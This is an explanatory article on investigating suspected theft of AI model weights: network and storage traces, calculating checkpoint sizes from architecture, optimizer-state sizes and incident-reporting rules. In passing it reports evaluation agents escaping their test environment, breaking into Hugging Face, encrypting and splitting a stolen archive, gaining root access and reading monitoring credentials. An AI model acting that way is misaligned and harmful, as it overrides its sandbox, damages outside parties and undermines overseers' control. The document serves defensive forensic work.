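# Identifying which AI model checkpoint was copied out in a suspected theft

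## What investigators see and what they need to name

In storage, a trained AI model consists of files full of numbers, and whoever copies those files has the model. A developer that suspects such a theft usually knows first how much data left its network, when, and to what address. Which saved model the data contained is harder to establish. The developer may be training several models at once, keeping dozens or hundreds of saved versions of each, and holding every version in more than one place. To identify the stolen one, investigators compare the traces of the transfer with the sizes, file layouts, hashes and dates of everything the developer had in storage at the time. (A hash is a short value that software computes from a file's contents; changing any bit of the file changes the hash.)

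### Parameters, tensors and checkpoints

A language model computes its output from its input using a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time over many thousands of steps. The parameters are stored in rectangular arrays called tensors. A tensor with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million parameters and takes up 134 MB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. The model's architecture determines the number and shapes of the tensors, which normally stay fixed through a training run while the parameter values change at every step.

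A checkpoint is the saved state of a model at one point in its training or tuning, stored as one file or as several files called shards. One run leaves many checkpoints, mostly because hardware fails, and engineers save at regular intervals so that a failure loses only the work since the last save. Researchers also keep older checkpoints so that they can go back if training goes wrong, or start a new experiment from the middle of an old run. Pretraining, the long first stage on general data, is followed by stages of tuning, which leave their own checkpoints. A run of 100,000 steps that saves every 1,000 steps produces 100 checkpoints. They all contain the same tensors in the same shapes, so they are practically the same size.

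Checkpoints then multiply into copies. A copy is one instance of a checkpoint in one place, such as a storage bucket, a local disk or the memory of a server. The training cluster writes a checkpoint to shared storage, an evaluation team pulls it onto its own machines, and the engineers who serve the model to customers load it onto servers in several regions. These copies often differ in representation, the numerical form in which the weights sit in the file:

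- Full-precision weights are the weights as training produced them, usually 16 bits each.
- A quantized copy has weights rounded to fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4, which makes it smaller and slightly different.
- Training state consists of the weights, the optimizer state (extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter) and some bookkeeping. Together they are all that an engineer needs to continue the run.

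A distilled copy, despite the name, is a separate and usually smaller model that a developer has trained to imitate a larger one. It has its own architecture and size.

Even the developer can lose track of a checkpoint. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down a family of internal research models whose agents had attacked outside systems. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI had shut down all known workloads and locked the weights by July 23. Staff found one more checkpoint of the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down on July 29.

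### Four kinds of trace

Byte totals come from the network logs of firewalls and cloud providers, which commonly record each connection's two addresses, start and end times, and number of bytes. That number is somewhat higher than the payload bytes (the bytes of the transferred content) because it can include network headers and retransmissions. Encryption hides the content of a transfer but barely changes its size.

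If the developer has switched on detailed logging, the storage system records each request for a file, including the file's name, the account that made the request and the time. These logs don't show when someone reads the weights out of a server's memory.

Investigators may also recover files or fragments from a staging machine, a computer or account where an intruder gathers data before moving it elsewhere. All of these traces have timestamps, which investigators can compare with each copy's existence window, the period from when it was written to when it was deleted.

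The July 2026 incident shows on a small scale how these traces behave, although none of the files described here held model weights. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. One agent workload downloaded a private 16 MB archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public page. The names, file count and hashes would no longer match the original, but the total size stayed near 16 MB. Agents also downloaded a private 731 MB file to a rented machine, then a few hours later pulled the same file into OpenAI's research environment through a relay. An investigator who added the two transfers together would have got 1.46 GB, twice the file's actual size.

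Investigators learned more about what had happened from recovered content than from byte counts, which could not have linked the agents' activity to a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for staging. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and that its investigation had also found the staging account.

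### Four levels of an answer

Investigators can answer "Which model did they take?" vaguely or very exactly. The examples below assume a developer with one model of 100 billion parameters and one of 30 billion.

| Level | Example of an answer | Trace that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | The 100-billion-parameter model | Byte totals, if the families differ enough in size |
| Representation | Its 16-bit weights, without training state | Byte totals, if no other candidate has a similar size |
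| Exact checkpoint | Step 80,000 of pretraining | Hashes of recovered files; timestamps, if only one checkpoint fits |
| Copy | The one in the evaluation team's storage bucket | Records of reads of individual files |

Investigators do not have to work through these levels in order. A read record with a full file path identifies the copy directly. The other three levels follow from it if the developer's inventory (its record of every copy of every checkpoint) is right about what was at that path. A hash match on a recovered shard is very strong evidence for a checkpoint and its representation, as long as no other checkpoint contains an identical shard. It does not show which copy the shard came from, because identical copies have identical hashes.

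Different models can have the same byte total. A model of 100 billion parameters at 8 bits and a model of 50 billion at 16 bits both come to 100 GB, so investigators have to identify the family and representation together. A byte total also can't distinguish between the 100 saves of a single run. A candidate is therefore a checkpoint and representation that could account for the observed transfer. Timestamps are mostly useful for ruling out copies that didn't exist yet, or had already been deleted, when the transfer took place.

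### Why the answer matters

A thief with the full 16-bit weights and enough hardware can run the model outside the developer's account controls and monitoring, and can tune it further, for instance to remove trained refusals. If the thief also has the training state, they can resume the developer's training run from the checkpoint. They can also resume from the weights alone, but the optimizer then has to rebuild its state from scratch. A small distilled copy gives a thief much less. It costs less to run than the larger model, but it reproduces only part of that model's behaviour and contains none of its weights.

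The tuning stage also matters, since a checkpoint from before safety tuning will not have learned to refuse anything. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, includes in its glossary the most advanced versions with few or no safety mitigations among those that make up a model's systemic risk. Some safeguards are not in the weights at all. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models compromised infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that the system prompt and surrounding software of its ChatGPT product can reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. A thief who has only the weights has neither of these safeguards, so a developer that judges the danger by testing its finished product will probably underestimate it.

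Once investigators know which stored copy was taken, responders can tell which bucket, machine or supplier the intruder reached, and so which credentials to revoke first.

### What the rules require

The strictest duty on stolen weights is in the EU Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may follow the Code or show compliance with the EU AI Act by other means. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2026. A developer that has signed the Code must send an initial report within five days of becoming aware, or suspecting "with reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the exfiltration of weights. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines exfiltration broadly, as access to or transfer of weights "or associated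 assets" from their secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. That wording seems to cover an intruder who opened the files but sent nothing out. Whether optimizer state counts as an associated asset is less clear, since the glossary does not define the term.

In the initial report, the developer must give the dates of the incident, the chain of events and "the model involved", to the best of its knowledge, and note what it does not yet know. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. Since "model" in the Code means the relevant version or versions, as the context requires, a report that names only a model family may fall short. The Code's list of what the report must contain does not mention the representation or the copy, though elsewhere the Code calls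 for a registry of the places that hold model parameters.

The two American state laws set a much higher bar. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) counts unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it meets a further condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the condition as access or exfiltration "that results in death or bodily injury". Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives a limit of 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, and names the state's Office of Emergency Services as the recipient.

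New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the version the governor signed in December 2025, according to the National Law Review, theft of weights and unauthorized access to them were reportable if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the 2026 amendment replaced this risk condition with California's narrower condition of death or bodily injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a 72-hour reporting limit, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The reporting form, as described by the risk and insurance publisher IRMI,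 has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model, but no separate entry for the checkpoint.

A theft in which nobody gets hurt would therefore trigger a report under the EU Code but not under the weight-theft clause of either state law. If an injury followed, the developer would have to connect it to the stolen weights before that clause applied, which is difficult without knowing which model the thief has.

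### The public record

As of mid-November 2026, the most recent reported case of intruders reaching model weights was at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, the company discovered that internal credentials had been misused. According to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), it said in its first notice that it had found no unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets. On October 24, an intruder used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach the company's development machines and run an unauthorized workload there. In its updated notice of November 9, the company listed incomplete model weights among the data intruders had accessed.

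News accounts disagree on what that means. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions datasets and "other AI-related data". The Russian business outlet Инк lists model weights without qualification. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg, mentions "partially created" models and ties them to the earlier of the two breaches. The difference matters because a few shards of a finished checkpoint will not run on their own, whereas a complete checkpoint from halfway through training is a working, though weaker, model. None of these accounts gives a model family, a representation or a training step.

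No comparable report exists for OpenAI, even though its agents gained extensive access to its own systems. On July 19, 2026, they gained root access to a machine underneath their test environment and administrator rights over a cluster in its managed cloud service. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) fairly calls this a breach of the lab's internal systems. OpenAI reports no theft of model weights, but it does not expressly rule one out; its assurance covers customer data, product functionality and availability. It later moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations to contain a model that had attacked others.

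Anthropic halted the pretraining of a new top-tier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of model parameters. The company disclosed this in the filing for its stock market listing, according to Таралеж's *Anthropic повече от месец е спряла обучението на нов модел*, which cites Reuters and reports no theft connected to the pause.

In older leaks, such as those of Meta's LLaMA and Llama 3.1 405B and of Mistral's Miqu, the files were on the open internet, where anyone could download and examine them. Investigators of a suspected theft rarely have the copied files, so they have to rely on file formats, storage logs and arithmetic. As far as the public record shows, no developer has yet published an exercise in matching an observed transfer to a particular checkpoint, so investigators have no worked case to check their methods against.

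## Calculating how large a checkpoint should be

Investigators who have only a byte total need checkpoint sizes to compare it with. They can read the sizes of existing checkpoints off the disk, but engineers delete old checkpoints to free up space, and the developer may have no record of how large those were. Investigators can calculate a deleted checkpoint's size from the model's architecture, usually to well within 1%. They can also use this calculation to check the inventory, since a recorded size that does not fit the architecture means the record contains an error.

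### From architecture to bytes

The calculation has five steps:

1. List every tensor in the model.
2. Multiply each tensor's dimensions to get its number of parameters.
3. Add up the parameters of all the tensors.
4. Multiply by the bytes per parameter, which is 2 for 16-bit weights.
5. Add the overhead of the file format.

If a developer keeps some tensors at a higher precision than the rest, investigators do steps 3 and 4 separately for each group and add the results.

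The list in step 1 is short for most language models because they are transformers, which repeat the same layer many times. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a row of numbers, whose length is the model's width. An embedding table at the input holds one such row for every token in the vocabulary. An output matrix of the same size turns the last layer's result into a score for every possible next token.

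Each layer in between has two main parts. The attention part, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens, has four matrices, called query, key, value and output, and works in parallel units called heads. Many models have fewer heads for keys and values than for queries, which makes the key and value matrices narrower and saves memory when the model runs. The feed-forward part processes each token separately and has three matrices in models built like Meta's Llama. The layer also has two short normalization vectors, which keep the numbers in a workable range.

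For a Llama-type model with L layers, width d, feed-forward width f, vocabulary V and a combined width k for its key-value heads, the count is:

parameters = L × (2d² + 2dk + 3df + 2d) + 2Vd + d

Inside the brackets, 2d² covers the query and output matrices, 2dk covers the key and value matrices, 3df covers the feed-forward part, and 2d covers the two normalization vectors. Outside the brackets, 2Vd covers the embedding table and output matrix, and the last d covers the final normalization vector.

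### What the file format adds

Most developers of open-weight models publish them in safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face. A safetensors file has three parts:

- The first 8 bytes hold a single whole number, the length of the header.
- The header is JSON, a plain-text format for names and values. It gives each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends.
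- The tensor data fills the rest of the file, with no gaps.

The file size is exactly 8 bytes plus the sizes of the header and the tensor data. A file with one 16-bit tensor of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains 134,217,728 bytes of data. Its header needs about 70 characters, so the format adds roughly 80 bytes.

Headers remain a tiny share of the checkpoint in large models. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has 1,137 tensors: nine in each of its 126 layers and three outside them. At about 120 characters per tensor, the headers of all its files total about 140 kB, less than one part in five million of the checkpoint's size. A model with hundreds of thousands of tensors may need tens of megabytes of headers, but its checkpoint takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

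The files that come with the weights can matter more. Configuration and licence files take up kilobytes, and the tokenizer (the table for splitting text into tokens) usually a few megabytes. Meta's Hugging Face repository for the 405B model also has a folder named "original", which in Meta's releases normally holds a second copy of the weights in Meta's own format. Someone who copied the whole repository could therefore move at least twice the calculated amount.

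### Llama 3.1 405B, tensor by tensor

Llama 3.1 405B leaked in July 2024, a day before its official release. Several outlets reported the size of the leaked files, and Meta has published the model's dimensions, so the leak can serve as a test of the method.

According to Meta's list of its Llama models, the 405B model has 126 layers, a width of 16,384, a vocabulary of 128,256, 128 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Each head is 128 numbers wide (16,384 divided by 128 query heads), so the 8 key-value heads have a combined width of 1,024. The list does not include the feed-forward width, which Meta's code derives from other settings. The code takes two-thirds of four times the model's width, multiplies it by a factor (1.2 for this model) and rounds up to the next multiple of 4,096, which gives 53,248.

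| Tensors | Dimensions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 2 × 16,384 × 16,384 | 536,870,912 |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 | 33,554,432 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2,617,245,696 |
| Normalization vectors | 2 × 16,384 | 32,768 |
| **One layer** | | **3,187,703,808** |
| 126 layers | 126 × 3,187,703,808 | 401,650,679,808 |
| Embedding table and output matrix | 2 × 128,256 × 16,384 | 4,202,692,608 |
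| Final normalization vector | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| **Whole model** | | **405,853,388,800** |

At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 811,706,777,600 bytes, which is 811.7 GB or 755.96 GiB.

### Why the leaked files were larger

The best source from the time for the size of the leaked files is Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024), an account by a Chinese developer community published on July 23. It describes a magnet link (a link for peer-to-peer downloads) to "about 763.84G" of files, which it says were first on Hugging Face, in a repository that later disappeared. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, a condensed and less reliable account, gives the same number but writes the unit as GB. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* put the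 size at "almost 820GB".

These figures agree, because 763.84 GiB is 820.2 GB. Some download programs count in GiB but label the result G or GB. If the size were 763.84 GB, the files could hold only 382 billion 16-bit parameters, 6% too few for this model. Confusing the two units causes an error of about 7%, which is enough to make investigators reject the right candidate.

Even in the right unit, the leaked files were 7.88 GiB larger than the calculation predicts, probably because they contain some of the weights twice. Meta lists two 16-bit versions of the 405B model, one with 8 key-value heads and one with 16. The 16-head version is for running the model on 16 processors at once. Each processor needs its own key-value head, and the model has only 8, so that version's files contain each head twice.

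In a Hugging Face discussion about removing the duplicate heads, a commenter, apparently from Meta, gave a practical reason for this arrangement. They said that a 405B model at 16 bits could not be loaded on 8 GPUs on any hardware they knew. Eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, a common size at the time, have 640 GB in total, well short of 812 GB.

Doubling the key-value heads adds another 33,554,432 parameters to each layer, or 4,227,858,432 across 126 layers. At 2 bytes each, that is exactly 7.875 GiB:

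755.961 GiB + 7.875 GiB = 763.836 GiB

The calculated total rounds to the reported 763.84 GiB. None of the reports of the leak mentions duplicate heads, so the explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, but the fit is very close because a size given to two decimal places in GiB leaves a range of only about 11 MB.

Other evidence shows that Meta's official files once contained the duplicates. In *update the config.json and the weights*, Rudra-ai asked the maintainers of a quantized copy to go from 16 heads to 8 because Meta had done so in its official repository, and they updated it. On the Hugging Face page for the same change to the base model, a user asked how the "8-kv" and "16-kv" models differed and got no answer. If the extra heads are exact duplicates, the two versions compute the same thing, and the "16-kv" version is 1% larger.

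The files now on Hugging Face fit the version with 8 key-value heads. After the first two files, the sizes in Meta's listing repeat in the order 4.63, 4.63 and 3.49 GB. These three add up to 12.75 GB, the size of two layers with 8 heads. With 16 heads, two layers would take up 12.89 GB.

The same 16-bit weights have therefore existed in two sizes, 8.5 GB apart. An investigator who compared the leaked total only with today's files would find it 1% too large and, if the tolerance were strict enough, would wrongly rule out the model. A developer's inventory should record such variants, even though an engineer would reasonably consider them the same model.

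### Models with many experts

VentureBeat's *Meta unleashes its most powerful AI model, Llama 3.1, with 405B parameters* reported that Meta built the 405B model as a standard transformer rather than a mixture of experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers have a large number of alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The parameters the model uses for any one token, called its active parameters, largely determine how much computation that token needs. But the checkpoint has to contain all the experts, because the next token may need different ones, so investigators must use the total number of parameters to predict its size.

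A model's name can lead investigators to underestimate the size of its checkpoint. Meta's list describes Llama 4 Scout as a "17b 16 experts model" and Llama 4 Maverick as a "17b 128 experts model". The 17 billion refers only to active parameters and would suggest a size of 34 GB at 16 bits. Meta gives the total parameter counts as 109 billion for Scout and 400 billion for Maverick, or about 218 GB and 800 GB. Maverick is within 2% of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, although the two have very different architectures. A developer with both in storage would need an accurate byte count to tell them apart by size.

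The method works just as well on newer and larger models. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active. It has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. In 60 of the layers the router chooses among 384 experts, each with three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048:

60 × 384 × 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 1,014,686,023,680 parameters

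The rest of the language model adds 11.7 billion weights. Moonshot publishes these experts at 4 bits per weight, with a 16-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, so they average 4.5 bits per weight. The other weights take 16 bits each.

| Part of Kimi K2.5 | Parameters | Predicted size |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by the router | 1,014.7 billion | 570.8 GB |
| Rest of the language model | 11.7 billion | 23.4 GB |
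| Image encoder | about 0.4 billion | 0.8 GB |
| **Total** | **about 1,026.8 billion** | **595.0 GB** |

The files on Hugging Face add up to about 595 GB. At 16 bits per parameter, the estimate would have been 64 GB from the active parameters alone and more than 2 TB from all of them.

### Small differences in architecture

Kimi K2.5 uses an image encoder, a separate network, to convert pictures into a form the language model can use. The encoder makes up a little over 0.1% of the checkpoint's size. Several other features also change a checkpoint's size, and short model descriptions often omit them.

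| Feature | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Padded vocabulary | Adds unused rows to the embedding table and output matrix, so that they divide evenly among processors | 1,000 more rows would add 66 MB to Llama 3.1 405B, or 0.008% |
| Tied embeddings | The model uses its embedding table as the output matrix too, so the file needs only one of them | Tying would make Llama 3.1 405B 0.5% smaller |
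| Extra prediction layers | Adds layers that learn to predict tokens further ahead | DeepSeek-V3 has 14 billion parameters in such layers, on top of 671 billion |
| Image encoder | Adds a separate network, sometimes with new layers in the language model | 0.8 GB in Kimi K2.5 |

Tying the embeddings can change a small model's size by a far larger percentage than a large model's. Llama 3.2 1B ties its embeddings and has 1.24 billion parameters. With a separate output matrix it would have 1.50 billion, 21% more, because its vocabulary is as large as the 405B model's but its layers are much smaller. An investigator who wrongly assumed a separate matrix would overestimate the 2.5 GB file by half a gigabyte.

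Adding vision can also increase the parameter count by much more than the size of the image encoder. In Meta's list, the Llama 3.2 vision models have the same text dimensions as the 8B and 70B models, plus 8 and 20 cross-attention layers respectively, which feed information from the picture into the text model. These layers and the image encoder bring the models to about 11 and 90 billion parameters.

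Published dimensions may be wrong. Meta's list shows Llama 2 7B with 8 key-value heads and a feed-forward factor of 1.3, which would give 7.24 billion parameters, or 14.5 GB at 16 bits. Meta's released files have 32 key-value heads and narrower feed-forward layers, which give 6.74 billion parameters, or 13.5 GB. If a safetensors file of the model still exists, the shapes in its header are more reliable than a settings list, because software needs the correct shapes to load the weights.

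### Why checkpoints of one run are equal in size

A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes whatever its value. Training normally changes only the values, so all the checkpoints that a run saves in the same format and representation contain exactly the same number of bytes of tensor data. Their headers are also the same length, unless the developer's software adds something to them, such as a step number.

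Tuning usually does not change the size either. Meta's list gives the same dimensions for the base and instruction-tuned 405B models, so with 8 key-value heads, each has 811,706,777,600 bytes of weights. No one could have told from the leak's reported size which of the two was in the download.

Even separate releases can be the same size. Meta lists five 70-billion-parameter text models in the Llama 3 series: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3. They all have 80 layers, a width of 8,192, 8 key-value heads, and the same feed-forward settings and vocabulary. Each has 70,553,706,496 parameters, or 141.1 GB at 16 bits. The only architecture setting that differs among them is for tracking token positions, and it adds no weights to the file. If a 141.1 GB transfer had left Meta in late 2024, its size would have matched all five finished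 models and every intermediate save from their training runs.

A developer may, however, add tokens to the vocabulary for tuning, such as one that marks where a user's turn begins. Each added token makes a 16-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B 65,536 bytes larger. Meta lists the base version of Llama 3.2 11B Vision as processing pictures in pieces of 448 pixels and the instruction-tuned version in pieces of 560, which probably makes the second slightly larger because its image encoder must represent more positions. Differences this small are visible in file sizes from a storage log, but rarely in a network total. Compression can also make checkpoints of the same size differ, because the compressed size depends on the values as well as their number.

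## Telling weights alone from full training state

A training checkpoint usually takes up six or seven times as much space as the same model's 16-bit weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 5 or 6 TB instead of 0.81 TB, a difference large enough to see even in a rough total of network traffic. But the ratio depends on the developer's optimizer and on what its software writes to disk, and some common choices lower it to three or four.

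### What Adam keeps for each parameter

Most developers of large language models train them with Adam or a close relative of it. At every step, the training software computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how much the model's error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradients are noisy because each step uses only a small sample of the training data. Adam smooths them with two running averages per parameter: the first moment m, an average of recent gradients, and the second moment v, an average of their squares. For a parameter w with gradient g, one step is:

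m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

The learning rate η sets the step size, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the influence of old gradients fades, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a parameter's recent gradients are similar, m is about as large as √v and the parameter moves by about η. If they mostly cancel out, m is small and the parameter hardly moves.

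Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up during the first steps. If an engineer resumes a run with the weights but without the moments, the scaled m equals g on the first step and the scaled √v equals the size of g. Nearly every parameter therefore moves by the full η, however unreliable its gradient. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLMTailor* that leaving out the moments can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

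A developer that wants to resume its run as if it had never stopped therefore has to save Adam's moments. A thief who has only the weights can start with a very low learning rate and raise it slowly while Adam rebuilds the moments.

Training software usually keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights. It does most of its calculations in 16 bits for speed, but the usual 16-bit format is too coarse for small updates. The next number above 1 that this format can represent is about 1.008, so a weight of 1 that should grow by 0.001 would stay at 1. The software therefore applies each update to a 32-bit master copy, then makes a new 16-bit copy from it for the next step.

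### Twelve bytes or fourteen

A 32-bit number takes up four bytes, which gives the usual multipliers:

| Saved item | Bytes per parameter | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| First moment | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Second moment | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| **Training state without a 16-bit copy** | **12** | **4.87 TB** |
| 16-bit copy of the weights | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| **Training state with a 16-bit copy** | **14** | **5.68 TB** |

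The last column uses 405.85 billion parameters, the count calculated for the version with 8 key-value heads. It shows what this recipe would produce, which may differ from what Meta stored. Storing the 16-bit copy is optional because software can recreate it from the master weights.

This option explains why published figures for the same size of model disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, counting 12 bytes per parameter for the master weights and both moments. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft paper on saving checkpoints faster, gives a rule of roughly 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB for a model of that size. It also counts the 16-bit weights, which account for the other 140 GB.

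Two estimates can also agree by coincidence. NVIDIA puts a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint at 782 GB, by which it means GiB, so its total is also 840 GB. But NVIDIA counts 16-bit weights, two 32-bit moments and 16-bit gradients, with no master weights. Gradients are unnecessary in most checkpoints because the software saves after the optimizer has used them.

Estimates of training memory include gradients, so they are too high for files on disk. Snowflake, a data company that tuned Llama 3.1 405B, calculated that training the model without any memory-saving methods would need 6.5 TB, or 16 bytes per parameter. This is 0.8 TB more than the larger total in the table.

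Size ratios cause similar confusion. *ExCP* (2024), a paper on a method for compressing checkpoints, puts Adam's moments at twice the size of the weights. This is right for 32-bit weights, but the same moments are four times the size of 16-bit weights. Investigators are safer working in bytes per parameter.

### How well the multipliers fit real checkpoints

The most precise published test is in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. The team measured a checkpoint saved at step 10,000 of training a mixture-of-experts model with 166.72 billion parameters. The checkpoint included the master weights and both optimizer moments but no 16-bit copy. Its files came to 1,863.33 GiB, compared with the 1,863.29 GiB expected at 12 bytes per parameter. Everything else in the checkpoint, including step counters,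 the configuration and the position in the training data, fitted into the remaining 0.04 GiB.

The same software can do much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, but this does not shrink the checkpoint, because the software derives the 8-bit values from the master weights and doesn't save them. An investigator who hears that a developer "trains in 8 bits" should therefore not assume a smaller multiplier. The number of GPUs affects how the software divides the checkpoint among files, but not the main total.

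Sun and colleagues' measurements are an equally good test of the 14-byte rule. Their checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B, which include 16-bit weights, were 112.47 GB each. The rule predicts 112.42 GB for the model's 8.03 billion parameters. For a Llama model with about 1.24 billion parameters, they measured 17.29 GB, and the rule predicts 17.30 GB.

*DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights and optimizer state separately. The researchers trained models on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, using DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for training across many GPUs. The three models in their breakdown ran on 4, 8 and 16 GPUs, with 16-bit weights and a 32-bit optimizer state.

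| Model | 16-bit weights | Optimizer state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 5.8 GB | 35 GB | 6.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 13 GB | 82 GB | 6.3 |
| 13 billion parameters | 25 GB | 148 GB | 5.9 |

With twelve bytes of optimizer state and two bytes of weights per parameter, the optimizer state should be 6 times the size of the weights. Rounding in the published sizes explains the small differences from this ratio for the first and third models, and nearly all of the difference for the second. The bookkeeping took up about 5 MB per GPU, or roughly 0.05% of each checkpoint.

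The totals are less exact. If the two larger models have as many parameters as Meta's Llama 2 7B and 13B, their checkpoints take up 14.1 and 13.3 bytes per parameter. The lower figure may be another case of confused units, since it would be 14.3 if the reported 173 GB were actually 173 GiB. These measurements are good evidence for the sixfold ratio, but they are too coarse to identify a model by its size.

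*DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments on the same supercomputer, in which five models of 3 to 70 billion parameters had checkpoints averaging 10 to 15 GB per GPU. At 14 bytes per parameter, the predicted size is between 10.5 and 13.1 GB per GPU for all five. At 12 bytes, it is slightly below 10 GB for two of them. Wang and colleagues mention a 10 GB checkpoint for a model of 0.7 billion parameters, for which the predicted size is 9.8 GB at 14 bytes per parameter and 8.4 GB at 12.

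### Optimizers that keep less

Developers can save memory by storing Adam's moments less precisely. According to the DeepSeek-V3 technical report, DeepSeek kept both moments in 16 bits and the master weights in 32. Other software rounds each moment to 8 bits and stores a scaling factor for each block of values, a method popular for tuning models on a few GPUs.

Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps only one moment. It computes each update from a whole matrix of averaged gradients, so it doesn't need a second moment to set each parameter's step size. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, on which Kimi K2.5 is based. Developers usually use Adam alongside Muon for the embedding table, output matrix and normalization vectors.

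| Recipe | Bytes per parameter | Llama 3.1 405B | With a 16-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 32-bit moments | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 4.87 TB | 5.68 TB |
| Adam, 16-bit moments | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 3.25 TB | 4.06 TB |
| Muon, one 32-bit moment | 4 + 4 = 8 | 3.26 TB | 4.08 TB |
| Adam, 8-bit moments | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 2.44 TB | 3.25 TB |

Three different recipes produce about 3.25 TB. The Muon total is 0.5% larger than the 16-bit Adam total because the tensors that Adam handles still have two moments. Only a storage log is likely to show that difference.

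Stronger compression is also possible. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026) tested a lossy code that uses a longer form for any value the short form can't represent accurately enough. On OPT-125M, a small language model, the code shrank the moments by 72% at the first of three checkpoints and 67% at the last. It shrank the complete checkpoints by 49% and 47%. Because the savings change during a run, investigators need the recorded size of each checkpoint.

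### When only part of a checkpoint leaves

An intruder may copy only the weight files from a training checkpoint. If these files hold 16-bit weights, the transfer is the same size as one from a serving bucket, 0.81 TB for the 405B model. The byte total then shows what the intruder has but not whether they reached the training storage. If the files hold 32-bit master weights, the total is 1.62 TB, the same as two 16-bit copies of the model.

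The two kinds of file may also be stored in different places. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, describes a system that saves the full training state to the training machine's own disk, where it is lost if someone replaces the machine. The system also exports 16-bit weights for serving and evaluation. An intruder who reached only the exported files could not take the optimizer state.

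Copying the optimizer files alone can give a thief the whole model. In DeepSpeed checkpoints of the kind that Sun and colleagues describe, these files contain the 32-bit master weights as well as the moments. They come to 12 bytes per parameter, the same as a complete checkpoint without a 16-bit copy. DeepSpeed stores the parameters as long flat arrays, but anyone who knows the tensors' shapes and order can cut the arrays back into tensors. If the optimizer files contain only the moments, as NVIDIA's breakdown implies, they come to 8 bytes per parameter and the thief cannot recover the weights from them. Responders should therefore check what the files contain before they treat such a theft as minor.

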